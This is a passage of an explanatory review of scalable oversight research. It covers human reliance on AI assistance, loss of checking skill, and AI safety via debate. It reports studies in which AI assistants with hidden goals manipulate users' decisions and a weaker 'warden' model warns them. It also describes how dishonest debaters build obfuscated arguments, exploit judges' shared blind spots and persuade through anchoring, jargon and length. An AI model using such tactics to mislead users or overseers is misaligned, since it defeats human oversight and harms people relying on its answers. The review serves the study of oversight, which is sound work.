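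People in the candidate-answer group often saw the right answer among the candidates. In the deception task, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, only 11% of those who picked a candidate chose the right one. The figure was 16% in a task about which of two replies a user had preferred. Both tasks had two possible answers, so they would have done better by guessing. The raters couldn't see Sonnet's ranking, so its written reasons probably swayed them.

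In one deception question, an AI system told a user that their demographic group was "statistically less likely" to have an eating disorder, which assumed that the user was male. When the user then asked what gender they were, the system replied that it had no information about their gender. All three unaided raters correctly called this reply deceptive. Sonnet preferred the answer that the reply was truthful, because the system did not know the user's gender. Sonnet also listed the correct answer and mentioned the earlier assumption, but two of the three people who saw both answers chose the wrong one.

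Gemini's subtasks often left people little to do. For the questions on cultural knowledge, Gemini answered 96% of the subtasks itself. Another question was which of two replies a user had preferred. Gemini's subtask was to pick the reply with more "empathetic and detailed" validation, and Gemini had already filled in an answer. All three people with this help chose the reply Gemini had picked, while the user and all three unaided raters had preferred the other.

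Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not establish the effect of the assistance. They collected data for the three conditions in separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random. Only 11 people judged the robot tasks without help, compared with 21 and 43 in the assisted groups. "Model wrong" means that the model answered incorrectly when working alone, and the help people saw could differ from that answer. On two sets of questions, the models could search the web when working alone but not when assisting people.

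The assisted groups did better when the model was right and worse when it was wrong, as would happen if people had moved towards the model's answers. A difference in ability between the groups would not easily explain this pattern, because less able people should do worse whether the model is right or wrong.

### What people can add

Human–AI complementarity, where people and AI do better together than either does alone, is possible only if they make different mistakes. Shi and colleagues measured the potential for it by counting the questions that unaided people got right and Sonnet got wrong, which made up 12.7% of the total. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe could therefore have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. When people had Sonnet's candidate answers, the share of questions that they got right and Sonnet got wrong fell to about 7%.

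People could add more to a model's answers than a second model could. On the questions set aside for testing, picking the correct answer whenever either Sonnet or Gemini gave it would have scored 74.9%, while doing the same with people and either model would have scored 78% to 79%. The two models were more likely to get the same questions wrong than people and a model were. This gives developers a reason to keep people involved even when people are less accurate than the models.

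In practice, nobody knows in advance whether to believe the person or the model. Shi and colleagues tried to choose using confidence measures, in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and source of answers. Even with the best rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better source alone. A confidently wrong model is a particular problem, because a rule based on confidence will not send its answer to a person.

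The review by Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining people with AI usually improves performance when the people are better at the task, but not when the AI is better. The results for Gemini's subtasks only partly fit this pattern. On the cultural questions, people scored 71.0% alone, Gemini scored 67.0%, and people with Gemini's help scored 72.8%. On the factual questions, people scored 80.4% alone, Gemini scored 89.2%, and people with Gemini's help scored only 76.7%. But on the robot tasks, people were slightly better than Gemini and did no better with its help than alone.

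Vaccaro's finding is discouraging for scalable oversight, because a judge who is weaker than the system usually improves their average accuracy by agreeing with it more often. This can also lead the judge to accept the few errors they would otherwise have caught, and catching those errors is the reason for having a judge.

### Two cases where help worked

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) studied lawsuits over unpaid debts. If the person being sued does not respond, a court can rule against them by default, but it must first check that the creditor has met certain legal requirements. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles, staff attorneys have about four minutes to check more than a dozen requirements, and the files in the study averaged about 55 pages. The researchers examined 188 cases in which the court had granted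 a default judgment, and 4% had a defect that should have prevented it.

One AI assistant recommends whether a legal case meets each requirement and highlights the supporting quotations and tables in the court documents. In a randomised experiment with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement. The gains were largest on requirements that involved a long search through the documents, where errors fell by as much as 62%.

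The assistant mainly saved the students from searching. They could read a highlighted date or sum of money and judge for themselves whether it met the requirement. But higher average accuracy does not show that they caught more of the assistant's own mistakes. Gemini's subtasks also raised average accuracy, even though people corrected fewer of the model's errors.

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a "warden", a model that watches a conversation and privately warns the user about possible manipulation but cannot block messages. Each of the 120 participants made four decisions while talking to an AI assistant: whom to hire, which files to share, which business strategy to present and where to invest. In two of the four conversations, the assistant had a hidden goal, such as steering the person towards a fund with a high broker's fee. Half of the participants had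 a warden, which was a weaker model than the assistant.

Assistants with a hidden goal achieved it 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. The warden also made people less likely to follow honest assistants, whose success rate fell by 8.6 percentage points. It gave the least protection in the hiring task, where it also too often misclassified a fair discussion of two candidates as manipulation.

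These results suggest that a warden weaker than the system it watches can still help, but whether it is worth having depends on how common dishonest assistants are. If every bad decision counts equally, the warden does more harm than good once about 80% of assistants are honest. If 99% are honest, being manipulated would have to be about 24 times as bad as ignoring good advice for the warden to be worth having. Manipulation might be that harmful in some settings. Some of the false alarms also did little damage. For instance, when the warden made people wary of giving an honest assistant access to a folder, they usually offered to share specific files instead.

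### Evidence or a verdict?

Where help worked, people could check what the AI told them against material they already had. Saunders's reviewers had the passage, CriticGPT's users had the code, and the law students had the court file. Participants in the warden study had the candidates' profiles or the figures for each fund. Sonnet's candidate answers also came with reasons, but a reason for thinking a message is honest often gives the reader little to check.

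But a verdict does not always ruin the help, since the court assistant gave one too. Shi and colleagues report that in a more direct test, by Rishub Jain and colleagues, people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and other evidence without the model's verdict. The evidence also has to be relevant. Recchia's participants gained nothing from a list of things to look up when many of the suggestions were unhelpful.

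It may also matter whether the assistant argues for the system's answer or against it. A critic that is wrong will often raise a false alarm about a good answer, while an assistant that wrongly proposes an answer can lead the person to accept an error they would otherwise have caught. A critic may therefore be safer when missed errors are the main concern, if people have time to deal with its false alarms. None of these experiments compared the two kinds of help on the same task, so the difference in their results could have other causes.

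Pointing to evidence works best when the judge lacks time or has not found the relevant passage. It helps less when the judge lacks the skill to evaluate the evidence. If a critic had told Liam Price that one step in his Erdős proof did not follow, he would have known where to look, but he might have been no more able to judge the criticism than the proof. If the critic had invented the flaw, Price could have rejected a correct proof.

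### Losing the skill that checking needs

People who use an aid for a long time may get worse at the task they are supposed to check. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of experienced doctors whose clinics had introduced an AI aid. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the aid was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards.

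The study included only 19 doctors, and the patients seen before and after differed in ways that affect how often doctors find adenomas. The number of adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, a result that is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that more studies were needed to confirm the effect.

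A study of fact-checking raises a similar concern. MIT News reports that people who used AI to check news for a month became worse at spotting misinformation without it. The 67 participants were 21% more accurate with AI, but their unaided accuracy on new items fell by 15 percentage points over the month, according to AI Spectrum India's *MIT study finds AI fact-checking tools may weaken users' ability*. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that the study had no comparison group that went without AI for the whole period, so the decline could have another cause. The same paper describes an experiment on a different kind of decision task that found no loss of skill after people stopped using AI.

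Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983: as a machine takes over more of the work, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is happening, but still has to step in when something unusual goes wrong. People overseeing AI agents may also approve so many routine requests that they stop reading them closely, and beginners may never learn the task well enough to check an agent's work.

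Mitchell and colleagues only review other people's research. The evidence for lasting loss of skill is still thin, but some of their remedies would be useful even if the loss is small. Reviewers could regularly do the task without AI, and write down their own view before seeing the system's answer. Organisations could also plant known errors in an AI's work and track what share the reviewers catch over time, to see whether it is falling. But an organisation can only plant errors that someone there knows how to make, so a high catch rate would be weaker evidence about mistakes that nobody there would recognise.

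## Why might debate let a weaker judge reach the right answer?

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, or over whether one answer is right, and a weaker judge decides who has won. If one system invents a flaw, the other can rebut it. Supporters of debate hope that each reply will narrow the disagreement until the judge can settle what is left.

### A novice and two experts

People had to choose between rival experts long before AI. A juror, for instance, may hear two engineers disagree about why a bridge collapsed. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can have good reason to trust one expert over another without becoming an expert. He considered five kinds of evidence, all of which can fail.

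| Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | The novice often can't tell whether the premises are true or whether they support the conclusion |
| Agreement from other experts | The others may all be repeating one source |
| Credentials and ratings by other experts | These also depend on experts agreeing with each other |
| Interests and biases | Both experts may have them, or their whole field may share one |
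| Track records | The novice can seldom find or check them |

Goldman thinks experts' track records may be the best evidence, because a question that only experts can answer now may later be easy for anyone to answer. Few people can work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. Evidence of bias is often easier to find. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

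A novice who can't follow the arguments may still learn something from how the exchange goes. If one engineer rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, Goldman takes this as a sign, though not proof, that the first knows more. He is warier of quick, fluent replies, since a well-coached witness can give those without knowing more.

Most of this evidence disappears when the two experts are copies of the same AI model. They have the same training, the same track record and an equal interest in winning, so the judge can only go by their arguments. According to *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply to Goldman, a novice can assess either the question or the experts, and has little hope of settling the question because the experts' training gives them such an advantage. Debate therefore has to turn a question for experts into one a novice can answer.

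### When competition informs a decision-maker

The economics paper *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In its model, the decision-maker can verify what the parties report, so they can leave facts out but can't make them up.

Competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker understands both the subject and the parties' motives. For example, if a house buyer knows that any seller with a good survey would show it, the buyer can treat a missing survey as bad news. If the decision-maker is less well informed or less shrewd, competition is not generally enough. Two drug companies whose products have the same side effect might both keep quiet about it.

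The exception relevant to debate is when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Competition can then make up for the decision-maker's lack of knowledge and scepticism, because each party wants to reveal the facts the other wants to hide. Competition can also make up for these weaknesses if the decision-maker is trying to do what is best for the parties.

Debate gives the two sides opposed interests, since one can win only if the other loses. Making sure the judge can verify their claims is harder. The result therefore supports debate best when the judge lacks only information and can check each claim against the source.

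### The rules of the game

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems more capable than their judges. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. Both may give the same answer, so neither has to lie. But experimenters usually assign one system a wrong answer to measure how often the judge picks it.

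The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say only experiments can show whether this is true in a particular setting, but they illustrate how it might work with two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debating where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

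The judge sees only the one line of argument that two well-informed opponents chose to pursue, not a full list of the advantages of each answer. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a beginner can't tell whether a champion's move is good but can watch two champions play on from it and count the score at the end.

### Finding one wrong step in 1,024

A long calculation shows how debate could help. Suppose Alice has added up 1,024 transactions on a bank account and reports the closing balance. Bob says her figure is wrong. The judge has time to check only one transaction.

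Alice states the balance after 512 transactions, and Bob says which half contains a mistake. If her figure is wrong, the first half must contain one, because both sides agree on the opening balance. If it is right, the mistake must be in the second half. Alice then states the balance at the midpoint of the half Bob chose, and he chooses again. Each round halves the disputed stretch, so after ten rounds only one of the 1,024 transactions is left. Alice and Bob agree on the balance before that transaction but not on the balance after it, so the judge can tell who is right by doing one sum.

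If Alice's closing balance is wrong, Bob can always follow the mistake down to a single sum. If every balance she states is correct, Bob will end up disputing a correct sum whichever halves he chooses. A judge who instead checked ten transactions at random would have only about a 1% chance of finding a single error. Doubling the number of transactions adds just one round, so twenty rounds are enough for about a million.

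Irving and colleagues use computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, to show how far this idea could go in principle. A judge working alone can solve problems in the class P, which take a manageable number of steps. With one adviser, the judge can also handle problems in NP, where the adviser finds the answer and the judge checks it, as with the factors of 8,051. With two debaters and enough rounds, the judge can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is a much larger class. It contains every problem that a computer could solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it took.

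One such problem is counting the prime numbers below a very large number. Alice gives totals for the whole range and for each half, Bob says which half she has miscounted, and they repeat this on that half until a single number remains. The judge only has to add, subtract and test whether that one number is prime.

This result requires both debaters to have unlimited computing power and argue perfectly, and the judge to follow a fixed procedure without mistakes. Irving and colleagues describe it as an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve every problem in the class. They also point out that halving fails when chance plays a part at each step. In a weather simulation, for example, Alice could choose a long run of individually plausible gusts that together produce a very unlikely storm, and Bob couldn't point to any single step as false.

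The judge also has to understand the last step, which in a debate about an advanced proof might contain terms the judge has never seen. Irving and colleagues hope that judges can often check such a step by its logical form. Suppose both sides agree that a "free functor" is the left adjoint of a "forgetful functor", that there is only one forgetful functor, and that it has only one left adjoint. Someone who knows none of these terms can still see that there is only one free functor. But Irving and colleagues expected this to leave readers uneasy, and a lot of expert judgement, such as a radiologist's suspicion about a shadow, is not deduced from definitions.

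### When neither side can find the flaw

Bob could trace the error in the bank account because he could work out the correct balance at any point. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described what happens when no such check is available. In debates about physics problems, with people as debaters and judges, they found that a dishonest debater could often build an "obfuscated argument", which contained a fatal error but was so large that neither side knew where the error was.

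They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime but does not reveal its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater argues that it is prime by picking some number X and claiming that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which. Anyone who could always tell would be able to find the factors, which is meant to be practically impossible.

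The honest debater can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere. The dishonest debater can say the same about the honest side's proof that the test works. The judge then sees two complicated arguments, and each debater rejects the other's but can't point to a flaw in it. Checking steps at random would not help much, because nearly every step of the dishonest argument is correct.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would succeed, because the honest debater might be able to explain that proving the test correct is much easier than finding the factors. But in the physics debates, they couldn't find an obvious difference between honest and obfuscated arguments. They also describe how to build an obfuscated argument. The dishonest debater chooses a supporting claim that sounds reasonable and has about a 50% chance of being true even if the answer is wrong, then defends that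 claim in the same way, and keeps going. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost any conclusion.

Barnes and Christiano's evidence is a set of worked examples, so it does not show how often AI debaters would find such arguments or how often judges would be misled by them. But it undermines the hope that two debaters could establish the truth of an enormous argument by exploring a small part of it. They conclude that judges can trust an argument only if it is small enough for someone to find a flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws would not overturn its conclusion.

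They also think the problem affects ordinary expertise. Experts are often justified in being 90% sure of something without being able to give an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Some of their confidence comes from having seen many similar cases. An honest debater in that position may have to build a long, unfamiliar argument for something it knows much more directly, and may be no better than its opponent at finding mistakes in that argument.

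### Writing the whole argument out

One way to avoid obfuscation is to allow only arguments that the honest side has time to search. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces debates in which one debater writes out every step, the other disputes one, and the judge checks only that step. The paper proves that the honest debater can win with little more work than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument.

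This requires an argument that Alice can write in full and that people could check step by step, given enough time. Such an argument may not exist or may be impractically long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument that is short when an AI system can judge its steps may become far too long to produce if a person must be able to judge every step. Debaters would then have to explore the argument without writing it all out, which brings back the problem that Barnes and Christiano found.

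Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider steps on which people disagree. In their example, Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study and predicts that 75% of human raters would say it has a clear flaw. If Bob challenges her, raters look at the study, and she wins only if close to 75% of them say it has a clear flaw.

This version needs another assumption, because small errors in many such predictions could add up to a wrong conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that if the probabilities of people's answers change by at most some small amount, the probability of the final conclusion changes by at most *K* times that amount. The number of human judgements needed grows with the square of *K*. With the constants in the published protocol, even *K* = 1 would require millions of ratings of the disputed step. The theorem therefore shows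 that the number of judgements need not rise with the length of the argument, but it could still be far too high in practice.

### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers, offers a way to debate arguments that are too long to write out. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true, without having to say which one is false. Alice must then choose one of Bob's probabilities that she thinks is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim.

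If Alice argued that RSA-2048 is prime, Bob could assign a 50% probability to each of her two claims about its factors. Alice would not know which probability to challenge, because she doesn't know where the factors are either. Her ignorance of the flaw, which protected her in the older kind of debate, now prevents her from winning. The mathematical argument relies on computational indistinguishability, which here means that Alice doesn't have enough computing power to tell Bob's estimates from the truth.

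The protocol makes it harder for false claims to win, but some true claims may also lose. Suppose Alice is honest and her conclusion depends on 100 independent claims all being true. If Bob gives each claim a 99% chance of being true, his estimates imply only a 37% chance that the conclusion is true. Alice needs a "stable" argument, one whose conclusion holds up when the estimates are slightly off. The guarantee that an honest prover can win covers only claims with such an argument, and it is unclear how many important claims have one.

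### How much does the judge have to read?

Debate would be of little use if the judge had to read millions of pages of transcript. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a calculation made up of *s* elementary logical operations, the judge needs to look up at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits (zeros or ones) in the question and the transcript.

Suppose a computation has 1,024 operations. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob names the one he thinks is wrong. The judge reads 13 bits: ten to learn which operation Bob means, one for Alice's result and two for the inputs to that operation. About a million operations would require 23 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved that the judge can't do much better. If the answer depends on every bit of an *n*-bit question, the judge has to read at least log₂ *n* bits.

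These results don't translate directly into hours of work. Reading a digit takes a second, but deciding whether a study has a serious flaw might take a specialist an afternoon. The model also assumes debaters with unlimited power and a judge who never makes a mistake. When a judge reads less, the verdict depends more on each thing they read. In the bank account example, it depends entirely on one sum.

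### Random mistakes and shared ones

Theories of debate often treat the judge's answers as correct by definition. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), for instance, human judgement is an "oracle", a function that returns yes or no for any question. Real judges make mistakes, and *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) notes that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it. Irving and colleagues had worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits one's existing beliefs. They suggested a majority vote among several judges as one remedy.

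Voting works well against random mistakes. Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent. All three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. More judges would raise this further. But if the judges all make the same mistakes, perhaps because they share a misconception, adding more of them doesn't help.

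| Number of judges, each right 70% of the time | Majority right, independent mistakes | Majority right, identical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 70% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 70% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 70% |

Debate can make shared mistakes more harmful, because the debaters influence which question the judge answers. Suppose a judge is right about 99.9% of individual steps but always wrong about the remaining 0.1%. If these blind spots are scattered at random, about 64% of 1,024-step calculations contain at least one. A dishonest Bob can choose halves that lead to a correct step the judge will wrongly reject, and a dishonest Alice can try to place her error where the judge will accept it. A judge who is right about almost every step could then decide a large share of debates wrongly if the dishonest debater knows those blind spots.

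Irving and colleagues found a simple version of this in their first experiment, in which the judge was a small image-recognition program. Only the debaters could see the whole handwritten digit. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing a total of six pixels from the pen strokes. The judge identified 59.4% of digits correctly from six random pixels and 88.9% when the debaters chose the pixels. Accuracy with debaters fell to 74.4% if the liar did not have to commit to one wrong digit in advance.

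Debate made the judge much more accurate overall, but the liar still won some of the time. The judge's mistakes were spread fairly widely with random pixels, while the successful lies in the debates were concentrated on eights and nines. It was particularly easy to pass off a five as an eight or a four as a nine, probably because the rules let debaters reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. An honest debater therefore could not point to the gap that shows a digit isn't an eight.

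### What would a jury need?

Judge hacking means winning a debate by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata analysed it in a 2026 paper on debates that repeatedly break a problem into smaller parts. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the Voudouris paper shows that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and argues that diverse juries might reduce the risk. It also argues that a jury has to be reliable on the worst claim a debater could steer it towards, because high average accuracy is not enough if a debater can keep finding the exceptions.

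Goldman's work on counting experts helps explain why the jury has to be diverse. He showed that a second expert's agreement is extra evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Suppose a novice thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. If one expert who is right 70% of the time endorses it, the probability rises to 70%. A second, independent expert of the same quality raises it to about 84%, but a follower who repeats whatever the first expert says leaves it at 70%.

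In *When experts disagree*, Coady agrees that simply counting experts is often a bad idea, but argues that agreement can have some value even when people didn't reach it independently. For example, a follower may have chosen carefully whom to follow. That care matters less when a jury faces a dishonest debater, because the debater can mislead all the jurors who follow the same person by fooling that person.

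Carro and colleagues tested panels of AI judges and found some support for the concern about shared errors. When most members of a panel used the same model and had been given the same false belief, majority voting preserved the error, and larger panels did no better. The researchers did not test voting on more varied panels, so it is still uncertain how much diversity would help.

A skill gap makes it especially hard to put together a good jury. Twelve people can differ in age, politics and occupation and still all know too little chemistry to judge a disputed step. If the wrong answer sounds more plausible to someone without training, most jurors may choose it. A chemist on the jury would help only if the others listened or the chemist's vote counted for more, and nobody could fill that role if no human expert could judge the step.

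## Do people without expertise judge AI debates correctly?

An experiment on debate needs judges who don't already know the answer and another method to compare debate with. Researchers usually choose consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge may question it. Consultancy stands in for ordinary RLHF, where nobody argues the other side. Researchers assign the consultant's answer at random, so it is wrong half the time, and a judge who believed every consultant would score 50%, the same as guessing.

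### Early experiments with hidden stories

The earliest of these experiments used QuALITY, the reading test from Bowman's sandwiching experiment, so the judges' disadvantage was a lack of information. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested debates with one turn per side, and then with two. According to Carro and colleagues, these short debates did not improve the accuracy of judges who lacked full access to the story.

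Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had more success in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, using human debaters who could quote from the hidden story. Judges reached the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Some judges were much better than others; the best two were right in all 36 debates they judged between them, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time.

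The advantage disappeared when AI systems argued instead of people. Judges scored 78% with debate and 80% with consultancy. The AI debaters quoted the story less than half as densely as human debaters did, and 35% of what they quoted was text they had already quoted, compared with 3% for humans. AI consultants also argued poorly for wrong answers, and debate adds little when judges can already easily spot a consultant who is lying.

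In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues ran debates about hidden stories with stronger language models as debaters, again using consultancy as a comparison. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) report in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* that Khan's human judges were up to 88% accurate. Judging also became more accurate when Khan's team optimised the debaters to be persuasive, which suggests that the extra persuasiveness helped the honest debater more than the dishonest one.

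### Contested claims about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues tested whether debate still works when judges have strong opinions. They recruited 68 people in the United States. Half held mainstream views on COVID-19, and the other half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. The judges assessed 121 factual claims, such as whether pregnant women with the virus are at greater risk of severe illness.

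Two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds, one saying the claim was true and the other saying it was false, and the judge could question either. Both could cite web pages. The researchers had collected unreliable pages as well as reliable ones, so the dishonest side had sources too. The judge could not open any of the pages. The judge's disadvantage was therefore mainly a lack of information, but the judge may also have lacked the skill to evaluate the pages, because many of the claims concern medical research.

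| | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven percentage points both among judges with mainstream beliefs and among sceptics. Its lead over consultancy was large among the mainstream judges, but among the sceptics it could be due to chance.

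When a consultant argued for a falsehood, judges who had started with the right answer gave it up 51% of the time. Jones and colleagues found a similar rate with an assistant that was always wrong. Across all consultancy sessions, judges ended up right in about 84% of those with an honest consultant and 37% of those with a dishonest one.

Consultancy looks worse here than it might in practice, because a real system would usually choose its own answer and be right more than half of the time. If it were right 90% of the time and persuaded people equally well, the same judges would score about 79% with consultancy, compared with the 70% they scored with debate. However, they would catch only 37% of its errors. With debate they would catch about 70%, but they would also reject 30% of its correct answers instead of 16%. If the system were right more than about 70% of the time, accepting all its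 answers would be more accurate than either method.

Rahman and colleagues also used better judges for debate than for consultancy. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then invited 51 of them to judge debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges had also had practice by then. Selection and practice probably explain some of debate's ten-point lead. The rise from 63% to 70% within the debate sessions is more reliable evidence, although less careful judges might have gained less.

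Debate also made people's confidence more realistic. The Brier score measures the average squared distance between a stated probability and the truth, so lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, in which they heard a single advocate. They would have scored better after consultancies by always saying 50%.

### Unfamiliar topics in science

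Carro and colleagues came closest to testing a skill gap. They chose ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and mirror molecules, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement per pair. Participants chose the statement they believed, read a debate about it and chose again. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which each had three turns of up to 100 words and no hidden text to quote from. The researchers told participants not to look anything up.

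The researchers also asked each person a broader question, such as whether anyone had ever built reliable supersonic aircraft, and selected the sample so that about half began with a false belief about it. In the main debate group, 45 of the 92 judges held the false belief, which explains why only 41.3% of the group chose the right statement before the debate, when guessing would give 50%. After the debate, 57.6% chose it. With consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

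The published rates imply that after debate, 19 of the 54 judges who had been wrong switched to the truth (35%), while only 4 of the 38 who had been right switched to the falsehood (11%). A group that starts below 50% can also improve by becoming unsure and guessing, since guesses are right half the time. But people who did that would drop true beliefs as readily as false ones, and these judges did not. After consultancy, the two groups switched at nearly the same rate, 44% of those who had been right and 41% of those who had been wrong.

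With a group of 92, the final score of 57.6% is still too close to 50% to rule out guessing. Two other groups judged a debate in the same way before moving to a discussion, so the last row of the table combines all three groups.

| Group | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Judged alone (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Later discussed it with other people (127) | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Later discussed it with two AI models (105) | 50.5% | 54.3% |
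| All 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% |

The result from 324 people is clearly better than guessing, with a margin of error of about five points. The average gain was ten points, but the widely quoted gain of 16 points comes from the group that started lowest and had the most to correct. The consultancy group started ten points higher than that group, and the difference between their final scores, 57.6% and 48.8%, could easily be chance.

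The rules may also have made lying harder. Each debater had to base its case on the broader belief, whether true or false. In one debate about American policy in the 1970s, the honest side pointed out that Concorde, a supersonic passenger jet, entered service in 1976. The dishonest side had to deny that such aircraft worked, and argued that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist". Without this rule, it could have admitted that Concorde flew and misled the judge only about the policy.

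No subject experts checked the statements. For example, the researchers counted it as true that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, but whether that is true depends on what counts as an organ. A well-informed judge could have lost a point on that topic.

### Votes and discussions

Carro and colleagues tested majority voting by sorting 216 of their judges into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the post-debate figure to 65.3%, the highest in the study.

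The gain from voting is about what simple probability predicts. If three people are each right 59% of the time and their mistakes are independent, their majority is right about 63% of the time. Weighting votes by confidence gave a net gain of two correct verdicts across 72 groups, so it may be no better than a simple majority. The researchers formed the groups afterwards from answers they already had, so the judges never met or voted.

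When at least two of the three judges started with the false general belief, even the weighted vote after the debate was right only 44% of the time. Jury theorists worry about shared mistakes of this kind.

Judges' confidence gave some indication of whether they were right. Among those who were at least 75% confident after a debate, 74% were correct. An organisation could therefore accept confident verdicts and send the rest for further checking, but if it required 85% confidence, it would accept only about a quarter of the verdicts, and a quarter of those would still be wrong.

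Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. In one condition, small groups talked online for three to ten minutes, with a researcher posting neutral prompts to keep everyone involved. Accuracy was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% after, though average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another condition, each person talked to two AI models, one arguing for each statement. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be due to chance, and confidence rose again. Talking something over seems to make people more confident whether or not they learn anything.

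### When one side uses manipulative techniques

Carro's debaters were equally free to be persuasive, but Gefei Liu and colleagues at Brown University gave one side an unfair advantage in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026). Each of their 369 judges read one debate about a detective story. One AI accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The judges never saw the story, an information gap that kept them from checking what the debaters said about it.

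In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to use one of four techniques. The first, anchoring, meant repeatedly returning to one fact from the opening as the standard for judging everything else. The second was using logical fallacies, such as pretending that there were only two possibilities. The third was describing ordinary facts in legal and technical jargon, and the fourth was making the speeches longer. The researchers used each technique to support the true accusation in half of the rewritten debates and the false one in the other half.

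The side that spoke first persuaded 67% of judges when it used one of the techniques and 50% when its opponent did. That gap corresponds to an average shift of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used the technique, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimated shifts were 11.1 points for length, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies. Only about 75 people saw each technique, and none of the four effects was statistically significant alone.

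Liu and colleagues selected these debates for their power to persuade. They showed each version to six AI judges and kept it only if at least one moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise they rewrote it and tried again. The 8.6 points therefore don't measure the effect of typical jargon. But a system trained to win debates would also discard what fails and repeat what works, so the selection makes the experiment a reasonable imitation of the danger such a system poses.

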